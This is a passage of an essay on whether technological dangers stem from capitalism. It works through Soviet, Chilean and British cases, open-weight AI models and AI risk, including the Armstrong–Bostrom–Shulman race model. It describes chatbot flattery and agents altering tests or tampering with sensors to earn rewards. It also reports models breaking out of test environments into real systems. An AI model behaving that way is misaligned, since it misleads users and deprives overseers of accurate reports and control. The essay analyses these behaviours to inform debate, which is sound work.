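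Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames the failure of OGAS on infighting between institutions. He rejects two common explanations, that Soviet technology was too backward and that a state built on censorship could not tolerate a network. The Soviet armed forces already had working computer networks, so engineers knew how to build them, but the army did not want to share its computers with civilians. The finance ministry feared that OGAS would strengthen the Central Statistical Administration, a rival that also wanted to control the project. Ministries went on to build their own computer centres, many of which could not exchange data.

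The American ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, went online in 1969 with government funding. Obsolete Capitalism (2016) reposted a summary of Peters's book that attributes ARPANET's success to well-managed subsidies and collaborative research. In a line quoted by e-flux, Peters himself sums up the contrast by saying that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists".

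Soviet ministries competed for budgets and authority, not for profit, and none of them could go bankrupt. They also had a reason to resist a computer network that a private firm in a market would not have had in the same form. Factory directors bargained with planners over quotas, and it helped them to hide how much steel they had. A network that reported stocks accurately would have taken this advantage away. The planned economy needed reliable information more than a market economy did, but it gave the people who had the information stronger reasons to withhold it.

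ARPANET, the American network, connected research computers as equals, while Glushkov designed OGAS as a hierarchy that matched the structure of the plan. Feenberg's theory would predict this kind of difference. But OGAS was never built, so we don't know whether it would have improved planning or only sent inaccurate figures to Moscow faster.

### The reactor at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was a Soviet design, the RBMK, with no close equivalent among Western commercial power stations. In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, which weakens if the water boils away. The RBMK used graphite to slow the neutrons and water only to carry off heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it turned to steam, more neutrons remained to split atoms, the power rose, and the extra heat made more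 steam. At low power, this positive feedback could increase the reactor's output faster than the operators could control it.

Soviet officials had practical reasons to like the design. It had developed out of the reactors that made plutonium for weapons, operators could refuel it without shutting it down, and it did not need the enormous steel pressure vessels that Soviet factories struggled to make. It also lacked the full containment building standard in the West.

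The control rods had another fault. Their lower sections were graphite, so when operators lowered fully raised rods to stop the reaction, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the power there. Engineers saw this effect in 1983 while testing a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers informed other organisations, but nobody changed the rods at Chernobyl or explained the danger clearly to the operators. The operators had also not learned the lessons of a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad, which officials had kept secret. During a badly run safety test in 1986, they withdrew most of the rods. When they then pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged.

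About thirty workers and firefighters died within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and the authorities moved some 116,000 people out of the area that year. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators. In 1992 an international panel of experts revised its earlier report, which had relied on the Soviet account, and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

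The engineers and ministries economised because they had output targets to meet and factories with limited capacity, and they hid faults to protect their reputations and military secrets. No shareholder gained from either. Private owners have hidden faults too. In 2002 the Tokyo Electric Power Company admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. But a Soviet operator who suspected a design fault had nobody independent to tell, whereas Japan had a press and a regulator outside the company. By the following spring, all seventeen of the company's reactors were shut for checks.

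The RBMK supports the claim that institutions shape machines, because a country with different factories and no weapons programme would have had little reason to build it. It also shows that a design can outlast the social system that produced it. Engineers altered the control rods and fuel after the Chernobyl accident, and Russia kept several RBMKs running for decades after it restored private property.

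### Cotton and anthrax

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, covered about 68,000 square kilometres and was the fourth-largest lake in the world. To grow more cotton, Soviet planners diverted water from the two rivers that fed the sea. The irrigated area in the basin grew from roughly 4.5 million hectares in 1960 to about 7 million by the end of the 1980s. Many of the canals were bare earth and leaked heavily. By the early 1980s the fishing industry had collapsed, by the end of the decade the sea had split in two, and by 2007 it had shrunk to about a tenth of its original area. Winds carried salt and pesticide residues from the dry seabed over the surrounding towns.

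Soviet specialists had foreseen that the Aral Sea would shrink, and some had calculated that the cotton was worth more than the fish. Farms paid little or nothing for water, so they had little reason to save it, and officials earned credit for meeting cotton targets. Capitalist countries have done similar damage on a smaller scale. Owens Lake in California was dry by the 1920s, after Los Angeles diverted its river into an aqueduct that was also publicly owned.

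Fisher argued that capitalism is inherently opposed to sustainability. The draining of the Aral Sea is consistent with his claim, since two systems can both be unsustainable, but it weakens the hope that ending capitalism would solve the problem. Irrigation to meet Soviet cotton targets drained the sea as thoroughly as production for a market could have. The basin's post-Soviet states have mostly continued irrigating. In Kazakhstan, however, a dam that the government finished in 2005 with World Bank money raised the water level in the northern part of the sea and brought back some of the fish.

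Biopreparat is a harder case for anyone who traces dangerous technology to profit. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet government created Biopreparat the next year. Officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, it secretly turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed more than 30,000 people at about forty sites. Outsiders could not check all his figures, but inspections and other defectors confirmed that the programme was huge. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a separate military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that officials blamed on contaminated meat until 1992.

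Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own biological weapons programme. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a state to build dangerous technology without any private firms, as Alexander's account of competition implies. The American decision to give up biological weapons counts against the idea that states cannot abandon a technique that works, although that decision was easier for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

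### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende, a socialist, was democratically elected president of Chile in 1970 and began to nationalise the economy. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other important industries, and it had trouble managing them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer worked on management cybernetics, which applied the study of feedback and control to organisations. He was especially interested in how a firm could stay stable while leaving its parts free to act.

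In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian Eden Medina describes a system with four parts. A telex network would carry figures from factories to Santiago, software would check them for signs of trouble, a simulator would let officials try out economic policies, and an operations room would display the results. Beer could get time on only one mainframe computer. For the network, the team used 400 telex machines that the previous government had bought in the 1960s and left in storage.

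The software compared each new figure with the expected value. If a cement works produced less than usual one day, the program estimated whether this was a passing accident, a sudden lasting drop or the start of a decline. In Beer's design, the warning would go to the factory first, and to higher levels only if the factory had not fixed the problem within an agreed time. That rule was a political choice built into the program, because the same computer and telex machines could have been used to report every bad day straight to the minister.

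A preliminary version of the software produced its first results in March 1972, and Allende visited a prototype of the operations room at the end of that year. Medina (2011) notes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that the system "was never completely implemented".

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open, track its trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where people most needed them. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, and Medina concludes that it helped the government survive. The network was the most ordinary part of the design, made up of standard office machines that a non-socialist government had bought. The novel parts, the forecasting software and the futuristic room, contributed little during the crisis.

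After the strike Beer became more ambitious about workers' control. According to Medina, he recommended that workers model their own factories, because he thought nobody understood a plant better than the people who worked there. He wanted them to use the operations room, and helped design controls for it that did not require typing. These were mostly proposals, and in practice the engineers who chose what to measure in each factory dealt mainly with managers. The early warnings gave factories some independence from Santiago but did not give workers any power over the people running the factories. The same daily figures could have helped a less friendly government watch workers, and Chilean critics of the project called it a form of surveillance.

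Flores drew a different lesson from the strike and came to think that no information system could solve Chile's inflation, shortage of foreign credit and falling copper prices, or stop a coup. The United States was restricting Chile's access to credit and funding Allende's opponents. On 11 September 1973, less than two years after Beer's arrival, the armed forces overthrew the government. Cybersyn shows that people with different aims will design a management system differently, but it did not run long enough to show whether its design worked better.

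### The Lucas Aerospace workers' plan

Lucas Aerospace made fuel systems and other aircraft parts at thirteen sites in Britain, and about half of its output was military. It cut about 5,000 jobs in the first half of the 1970s. Shop stewards, who represented the unions in the workplace, had formed a joint committee across the sites called the combine. In January 1976 the combine presented an alternative plan for the company, with 150 product ideas in some 200 pages, according to *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017).

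The products included kidney dialysis machines, a cart for children with spina bifida, heat pumps, and a bus that could also run on railway lines. MayDay Rooms, a London archive that holds the combine's papers, also lists wind turbines and hybrid power packs. The plan also proposed remote-controlled machines that would copy a skilled operator's movements, much as General Electric's record-playback system had. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) gave its first aim as protecting members' "right to work" and its second as making things useful to society.

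Managers refused to discuss the plan with the combine, the committee that had written it. They said that aircraft were already socially useful, since civil aircraft served business and pleasure and the country needed military aircraft for defence. They also denied that cuts in defence spending had done the company much harm, and expected military orders to bring in about £200 million over the next decade. They would negotiate only with the separate unions at each site, so they never recognised the combine.

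Tony Benn, the Labour industry minister, was an early supporter of the combine and called his meeting with it one of the most inspiring he had ever attended. But his successors referred the combine back to the unions, where some officials saw it as a rival. Les Huckfield, a junior minister, gave the most substantial reasons for caution. He thought that conversion would take about five years and that the company would have to win markets for the new products. He also said that if Lucas made dialysis machines, somebody at a firm that already made them might lose their job. The combine had counted on the government to buy many of its products, but the government was cutting spending.

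Huckfield's doubts were reasonable, but nobody tested them by making a few of the products to see whether they lost money. Managers rejected the plan largely because accepting it would have let shop stewards help decide what the company made, which fits Noble's account of managers protecting their authority. Private companies later built large businesses on heat pumps, wind turbines and hybrid vehicles. The workers were therefore right about the technology, and it could be produced under capitalism, but the workers had no right to choose what they made.

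The combine did not think state ownership would be enough either. It distrusted Labour's plan to nationalise the aircraft industry because an earlier Labour government had encouraged the mergers that the combine blamed for the job losses.

### American, Chinese and Swiss AI

A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous number of examples. It stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights, or parameters, which anyone with access to them and enough computing power can copy and run. Developers can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, publish only the weights ("open-weight"), or also publish the training data and code ("fully open").

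In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that alternatives to the costly AI race between American companies already exist. He points to Chinese developers, who give away "smaller, more efficient, more affordable models", and to Swiss public institutions, which built a model called Apertus.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the first of these gaps with scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. His figures are for 3 December 2026.

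| Model | Developer | Training data | Release | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, an American company | Not public | Closed | 368, the highest score |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, a Chinese start-up | Rarely public for open-weight models | Weights | 337, or 93 days behind |
| Ergo | Amazon, an American company | Rarely public for open-weight models | Weights | 323, or 177 days behind |
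| Apertus 1.5 (70 billion parameters) | Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Public, with owners' opt-outs respected | Weights, data and code | Not in Raschka's comparison |

Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models.

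Kimi does not fit Schneier's description well. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a personal computer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth of 215 models on a different index, but reports that it used 150 million tokens (pieces of words) to complete the tests, compared with a median of 87 million. Other Chinese models are small and efficient, such as the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. But the most capable Chinese model has caught up by being very large, like American models.

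It is also doubtful that Kimi came from a different economic system in the sense that matters here. The Chinese state guides investment and limits what chatbots may say, but Moonshot is a start-up that hires workers and competes for customers. Amazon publishes weights too, so the practice is not unique to China. A company a few months behind has a commercial reason to give its model away, because it will win more users that way than by charging for the second-best product. Schneier himself suggests that China's aims are wide adoption and national influence. The main difference for users is the terms of access. A hospital can alter Kimi and run it on its own servers, but it can use Claude only through a service that somebody else controls.

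Apertus differs in how it was trained as well as in access. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training the first version on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. They removed pages from websites whose owners had, by January 2025, posted a file telling automated crawlers to keep out, even if crawlers had collected the pages years earlier. They also changed the training method so that the model skips some tokens in each passage, which makes the passage hard for the model to learn to recite. In tests, this worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in training.

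Schneier slightly overstates this when he writes that all the data was "validated to be licensed for use with AI". The developers excluded sources with restrictive licences and respected refusals, but an author who has never heard of crawlers has neither refused nor given permission. Their approach still differs meaningfully from that of companies that will not say what data they used.

Apertus is otherwise conventional. It is a Transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models use. It runs on Nvidia chips, and its training code is adapted from Nvidia's. Figures in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) show that data sets prepared by Nvidia made up about 22 per cent of the text in the last main stage of training. The Swiss team kept the program and changed the constants, roughly as a cooperative might do with the couriers' app.

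Apertus is much less capable than competing models. An engineer at a company that uses it, quoted in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. Version 1.5, from July 2026, is better but still trails smaller open-weight models. On 500 mathematics problems, the larger Apertus solved 64 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 96 per cent for Google's Gemma 4, with extended reasoning turned off for all three. On graduate-level science questions, Apertus scored 32 per cent and Gemma 4 scored 72 per cent.

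Openness and scruples about data probably lower performance somewhat, but they cannot account for the whole gap. Xu and colleagues also tested OLMo, a fully open model from an American non-profit institute. With reasoning turned on, a version of OLMo with less than half as many parameters as Apertus scored 79 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, while Apertus scored 22. Public funding does not explain the gap on its own either, since K2, a fully open model from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, scored 75.

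Money and computing power explain more of the gap with the leading companies. The Swiss team shared a supercomputer with other scientific projects, one of which needed the whole machine for about two weeks. The team trained the larger version of Apertus 1.5 on half the planned data to free capacity for the next model. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity complained that Apertus had cost ten million Swiss francs, but the leading companies spend billions of dollars a year.

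Apertus can be useful without matching frontier models. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, quotes a project leader as saying that it "is not about competing with frontier models". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Swissinfo reports that it has had more than four million downloads and at least seventy outside uses, but that a Zurich agency has not yet found it good enough for client projects.

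Schneier is right that public institutions can build a working model on different terms, but his examples do not show that they can match frontier models, or do without the chips, methods and data that companies have developed. A government that wanted a public model for translation could follow the Swiss example now. One that wanted a public alternative for advanced research or software would have to spend far more, or start from Chinese or American weights and accept whatever went into them.

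### How the cases bear on the dispute

Marx, Lenin and Fisher were right that new owners can run old machines. Allende's government used telexes left by its predecessor, and the Swiss universities use Nvidia's chips. Gastev's institute shows what can go wrong if the new owners also keep the old idea of a worker's purpose.

These cases support the claim by Panzieri, Noble and Feenberg that institutions shape designs, but the strongest evidence is uncomfortable for them because the RBMK reactor, the most distinctively Soviet machine among the cases, was worse. Beer's rule about early warnings and the Swiss limits on memorisation are more attractive examples. Both came from people who had deliberately asked whom the system should serve. The absence of private owners did not make Soviet ministries ask that question.

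Ellul expected socialists to adopt whatever method was most efficient, and Soviet Taylorism fits his theory. OGAS does not, because ministries that were supposed to want efficiency blocked a system that promised it. The evidence fits Land's theory even less well, since governments paid for both ARPANET and the Soviet military networks. His defenders could correctly reply that private companies turned ARPANET's successor into something billions of people use, and that no planned economy has done anything comparable. But that reply is about which system spreads technology faster, while Land's theory requires capitalism and technology to be the same thing.

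## Whether fears about technology are fears about capitalism

Technology can be dangerous without capitalism, as it was when Soviet ministries built a dangerous reactor and a huge biological weapons programme. Still, many people who worry about new technology seem to worry mainly about what companies will do with it. In a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, the American science fiction writer Ted Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and he thought this was true of most other technology too. He argued that companies lay people off to reduce their costs, and that no technology is fundamentally about putting people out of work.

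Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said much the same to the Financial Times in September 2025. He predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. Ma (2025) quoted him in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment* as saying, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." Fortune (2025) later quoted his view that the big companies' investments in AI could not pay off unless it replaced human labour. That is probably too strong, because customers also pay for things no worker did before, such as instant translation of a private conversation.

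Chiang thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. His thought experiment suggests that people fear losing their income. Because Denmark is capitalist, it also suggests that a welfare state can relieve much of that fear without replacing capitalism.

In the fuller transcript, Klein also mentions people who think a superintelligent AI would "kill us all" and asks what lies behind that worry. Chiang's answer was mostly about jobs. Danish unemployment insurance would help people who lost their jobs to machines, but it would not address the risk of AI killing people. Chiang was not worried about that risk for a separate reason. He expected software to progress slowly from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, a mouse and a dog, without a sudden leap past humans. Progress since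 2021 has been far faster than this suggests.

In the interview, Chiang also said he feared that people would one day create software capable of suffering and treat it even worse than they treat animals. Profit explains part of how people treat animals, but cruelty to them is much older than capitalism. His claim was about most fears, and this one is an exception.

Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity after it becomes superintelligent at 10 to 20 per cent, and he too does not attribute this risk to the economic system alone. In Rogelberg (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, he says that short-term profits drive the companies' owners, while curiosity drives the researchers. That curiosity would remain if the companies changed owners. He proposes giving AI something like a maternal instinct towards people, which would not change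 who owns it.

### Schneier's two kinds of problem

In his August 2026 essay, Schneier quotes Chiang's remark and uses it to sort AI's problems into two groups. He considers some problems technical, such as when a model lacks context, mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick. He attributes others to incentives under capitalism, such as when AI benefits only a few people, the public pays for the electricity, or a company takes publishers' content and revenue. He thinks societies can make separate choices about each group, and that confusing them leads to bad policy.

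Schneier's main example is an AI assistant that makes a doctor much faster. The doctor could spend the extra time listening to patients, or the practice's managers could give the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. He says market incentives will decide which happens. Hinton draws a more cheerful conclusion from almost the same example. He told an interviewer that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price, because there is almost no limit to how much people want. If he is right, the four colleagues could keep their jobs even in a practice run for profit. The result depends on how much more care patients or insurers will buy, as well as on who owns the practice.

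Schneier puts flattery on the technical list. He writes that chatbots tell people what they want to hear far more than humans do, even when it is untrue or bad for them. But his explanation is about incentives, because he says developers choose to train models that please their users.

Flattery belongs on both lists. Developers usually train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers and making the model more likely to give the sort they prefer. If the judges like agreement a little more than they should, the model learns to agree. A health ministry that trained a chatbot this way would have the same problem and would need a technical remedy, such as judges who check the facts before they choose. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has less reason to look for that remedy. Commercial pressure can also help. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,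 withdrew a fawning update within days, after users complained, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. But users don't complain about milder flattery, which they enjoy without noticing.

Schneier's reforms would tax AI companies' profits, make them pay for the energy they use and enforce competition law against them. The companies would remain privately owned, so his "capitalism problems", like Chiang's, are mostly problems of weakly regulated capitalism. Neither of Schneier's lists includes the danger that worries Hinton most, an AI that becomes a "bad actor" itself.

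### Which dangers would remain under another owner?

Another way to sort these dangers is to ask which would remain if a public agency or a cooperative took over the technology, with the same knowledge and the same rivals as before. It helps to distinguish the hazard, which is the harm a technology can do because of how it works, from the pressure, which is whatever gives people a reason to build it, run it too hard or skip precautions.

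| Danger | Hazard under any owner | Pressure from profit | Pressure on other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Some people's skills lose their value | The firm keeps the wages it saves | Tight budgets, cheaper rivals |
| Misaligned AI agent | Training does not reliably produce the intended goals | Early release wins customers | Prestige, military advantage |
| Engineered pathogen | The knowledge and equipment can kill on a large scale | Suppliers gain from easy sales | Weapons programmes |
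| Reactor accident | Fuel stays hot and radioactive after shutdown | Idle plants lose money | Output targets, official secrecy |

Ownership matters most for layoffs. Suppose software does half the work of a firm with a hundred employees. A private owner can dismiss fifty of them and keep the money saved on wages. If the employees own the firm, they can all work half the hours for the same pay, provided the software is cheap and customers keep paying the same price. But customers may not keep paying that price, because a rival that dismisses half its staff can charge less. A society that wanted shorter hours would need a rule that applied to both firms.

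Income is also only part of what people lose. Hinton rejected a basic income as an answer to mass unemployment, saying it "won't deal with human dignity". Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes a man whose team now gives its hardest technical problems to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He does not mind that Claude solves them, but he minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority. A workers' cooperative could not prevent that unless its members agreed to use the software less.

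A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, developers might train an agent to write programs by rewarding it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The agent may learn to write good programs, but it may also learn to alter the tests. This explanation does not depend on who owns the agent, so a university would have the same problem. Fortune (2026) quotes an insider named Marks, who says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of test environments and into real companies' systems without being asked.

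Ownership affects how a developer responds when it finds such an agent. The developer can delay the release until it understands the fault, or patch the agent and sell it. A company that is short of money has a strong reason to sell, but a public laboratory with no customers may still have a general or a minister demanding results.

Nuclear reactors are hazardous because of their physics, whoever owns them. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off roughly 200 megawatts just after it shuts down, because the products of fission keep decaying. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt. Chernobyl showed that government ministries can be as careless about this hazard as companies. But owners affect the odds of an accident through the reactor they choose, the maintenance they pay for and how they treat employees who report faults.

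### The vulnerable world argument

An engineered pathogen differs from a reactor because a few people might be able to use it against everyone else's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered such technologies in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball partly because the uranium or plutonium they need is very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.

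His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, there is no effective global governance, and people have very different motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

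None of these conditions depends on the economic system. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Bostrom's view that for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, "some residual fraction of humans" would choose it. Suppose anybody could make a lethal pathogen, and only one person in ten million wanted to. In a world of eight billion, that would be 800 people. If a fairer society reduced their number by nine-tenths, 80 would remain, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

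In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extreme cases. This is a fair challenge to people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable. Bostrom's paper instead argues that if a technology did let small groups cause extreme damage, ordinary government would not be enough to contain it.

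Profit still has some effect on how easily someone could make a pathogen. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA compete on price, and checking each order for dangerous sequences costs money. A law requiring every supplier to check would remove the advantage of skipping the check. Bostrom also described vulnerabilities that arise from ordinary incentives, such as a more severe kind of global warming in which everybody gains a little from an activity that ruins the climate. Changing what people gain could solve these problems, but it would not deter someone who wanted to cause a pandemic.

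### The case for blaming capitalism

The ownership test shows that capitalism does not create every hazard, but capitalism could still be the main reason people are rushing into the hazards of AI. The American journalist Garrison Lovely argued this in early 2024, in a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He took the risk of extinction seriously, which was unusual on the left. He wrote that an obedient AI with human-level abilities would be the worker capitalists dream of, since it would need no wages and could not join a union. Most of the money spent on AI therefore goes into making it more capable and profitable. Lovely thought the loud quarrel between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms had hidden a more important division, which he called "capitalism versus humanity", between those who want AI to make money and those who want it to serve people.

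Critics replied that the Soviet Union had built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism, and that the Chinese state is also eager for advanced AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had told Lovely much the same during his research. Lovely answered that governments must weigh military and economic advantage against stability and popular support, while a company can pursue profit and leave others to bear the risk.

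A hypothetical example shows the strength of this answer. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $100 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $500 billion, so releasing the model is a terrible idea. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the release looks profitable. A government whose citizens would bear all the damage would refuse. But if nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other countries, its citizens' expected loss would be $50 billion, and a government that cared only about them might also accept the risk. Public ownership would make the decision-maker count more of the harm, but not all of it.

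In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend and value, is also an economic problem, because an economy that pursues endless growth is not itself aligned with human wellbeing. They think that developing very capable AI in such an economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, possibly at humanity's expense. They want AI to aim at "satisficing", which means reaching several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. They suggest that an AI tasked with giving everyone enough while respecting environmental limits is less likely to lead to disaster than one tasked with maximising economic output.

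O'Neill and colleagues move too quickly from the aims of an economy to the aims of a machine. A company that wants to grow usually trains its model to predict text, please users or complete tasks, not to maximise national income. Misalignment arises because the model may learn something slightly different from what the trainers wanted. A society with modest economic goals would still face this problem. It might reward an agent for keeping a river's pollution below a limit, and the agent might learn to tamper with the sensor. O'Neill and colleagues have a better answer when they recommend specialised tools over agents that act on their own, but a profit-making company could follow that advice and a public agency could ignore it.

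They are more persuasive about how much AI people will build and for what uses. More efficient computers may not reduce electricity use, because people use more computing when it is cheaper, so they propose caps on resources as well as better technology. They also compared 417 occupations to see whether the jobs most exposed to automation were the ones people disliked. Jobs that were more exposed on 2013 estimates tended to be less satisfying and meaningful, but this pattern weakened or even reversed on 2023 estimates, which include language models. In a market, businesses use AI wherever it saves or earns the most money, and workers' enjoyment of a task affects that choice only if they can bargain over it.

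Reports from late 2026 give this side some of its best evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can Be Released Safely* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, sell narrower products to fewer customers, or stop training more powerful models. Meanwhile, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not too dangerous.

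Commercial secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders cannot easily judge that reason, because the same secrecy protects the company's lead and may also slow a dangerous race. A government laboratory would probably have classified the evidence.

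The insiders give reasons other than money. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that, without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". Some of that pressure comes directly from governments. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which the American Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The customer pressing for fewer restrictions was a state, but its pressure was so effective because another company was ready to take the contract.

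### A race without profit

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how a race could make every competitor take risks. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. As μ gets smaller, the result depends less on capability and more on which teams take fewer precautions.

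The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and that none of them knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it has now made a disaster more likely by *d*. Teams stop cutting their precautions when the gain equals the loss:

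(*d*/μ) × *s* × *e* = *d*/*n*

*s* = μ/(*e* × *n*)

If the second formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With μ set at 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

If the two teams with an enmity of 1 both chose complete safety, each would win half the time without a disaster, so the race would be worth 0.5 to each on average. Instead, each ends up with 0.25, because half of its wins turn into disasters. Neither team can do better by becoming more careful alone.

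The calculation doesn't require anyone to make a profit, since enmity may come from fearing a rival's army as well as from wanting its customers. Two defence ministries could easily be more hostile to each other than two companies, whose shares often belong to the same pension funds. In the model, a change of ownership helps only if it reduces enmity or the number of teams. If five companies with an enmity of 0.5 became two national projects with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall only from 60 to 50 per cent. A single international project would remove the race, but the countries would first have to trust one another enough to join it.

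If both teams in the model's 50 per cent case learned exactly how capable each of them was, the risk would rise to 67 per cent, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is some reason to keep progress secret, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Real races are less simple, since they can have several winners, last for years and give competitors time to respond to one another. *AI races*, an unpublished paper by Ord, argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety because all of them would prefer other arrangements, such as agreeing to publish their safety research or drawing lots to decide who drops out. These arrangements work only if somebody can enforce them. A government could enforce them on companies in its own country, but rival governments have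 no authority above them. A race between states may therefore be harder to stop than one between firms.

### How much varies within one economic system

If capitalism determined how safe AI is, companies in the same economy should produce similarly safe models. As an invented example, suppose a tester gave the same tasks to AI agents from two American companies, and one company's agents cheated in 1 per cent of runs and the other's in 64 per cent.

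Both companies would face the same laws and the same need to win customers, so the economic system alone could not explain why one did sixty-four times worse. The result would also mean that a company under commercial pressure can produce agents that seldom cheat on such tasks. But a model that rarely cheats in tests could still do something much more harmful.

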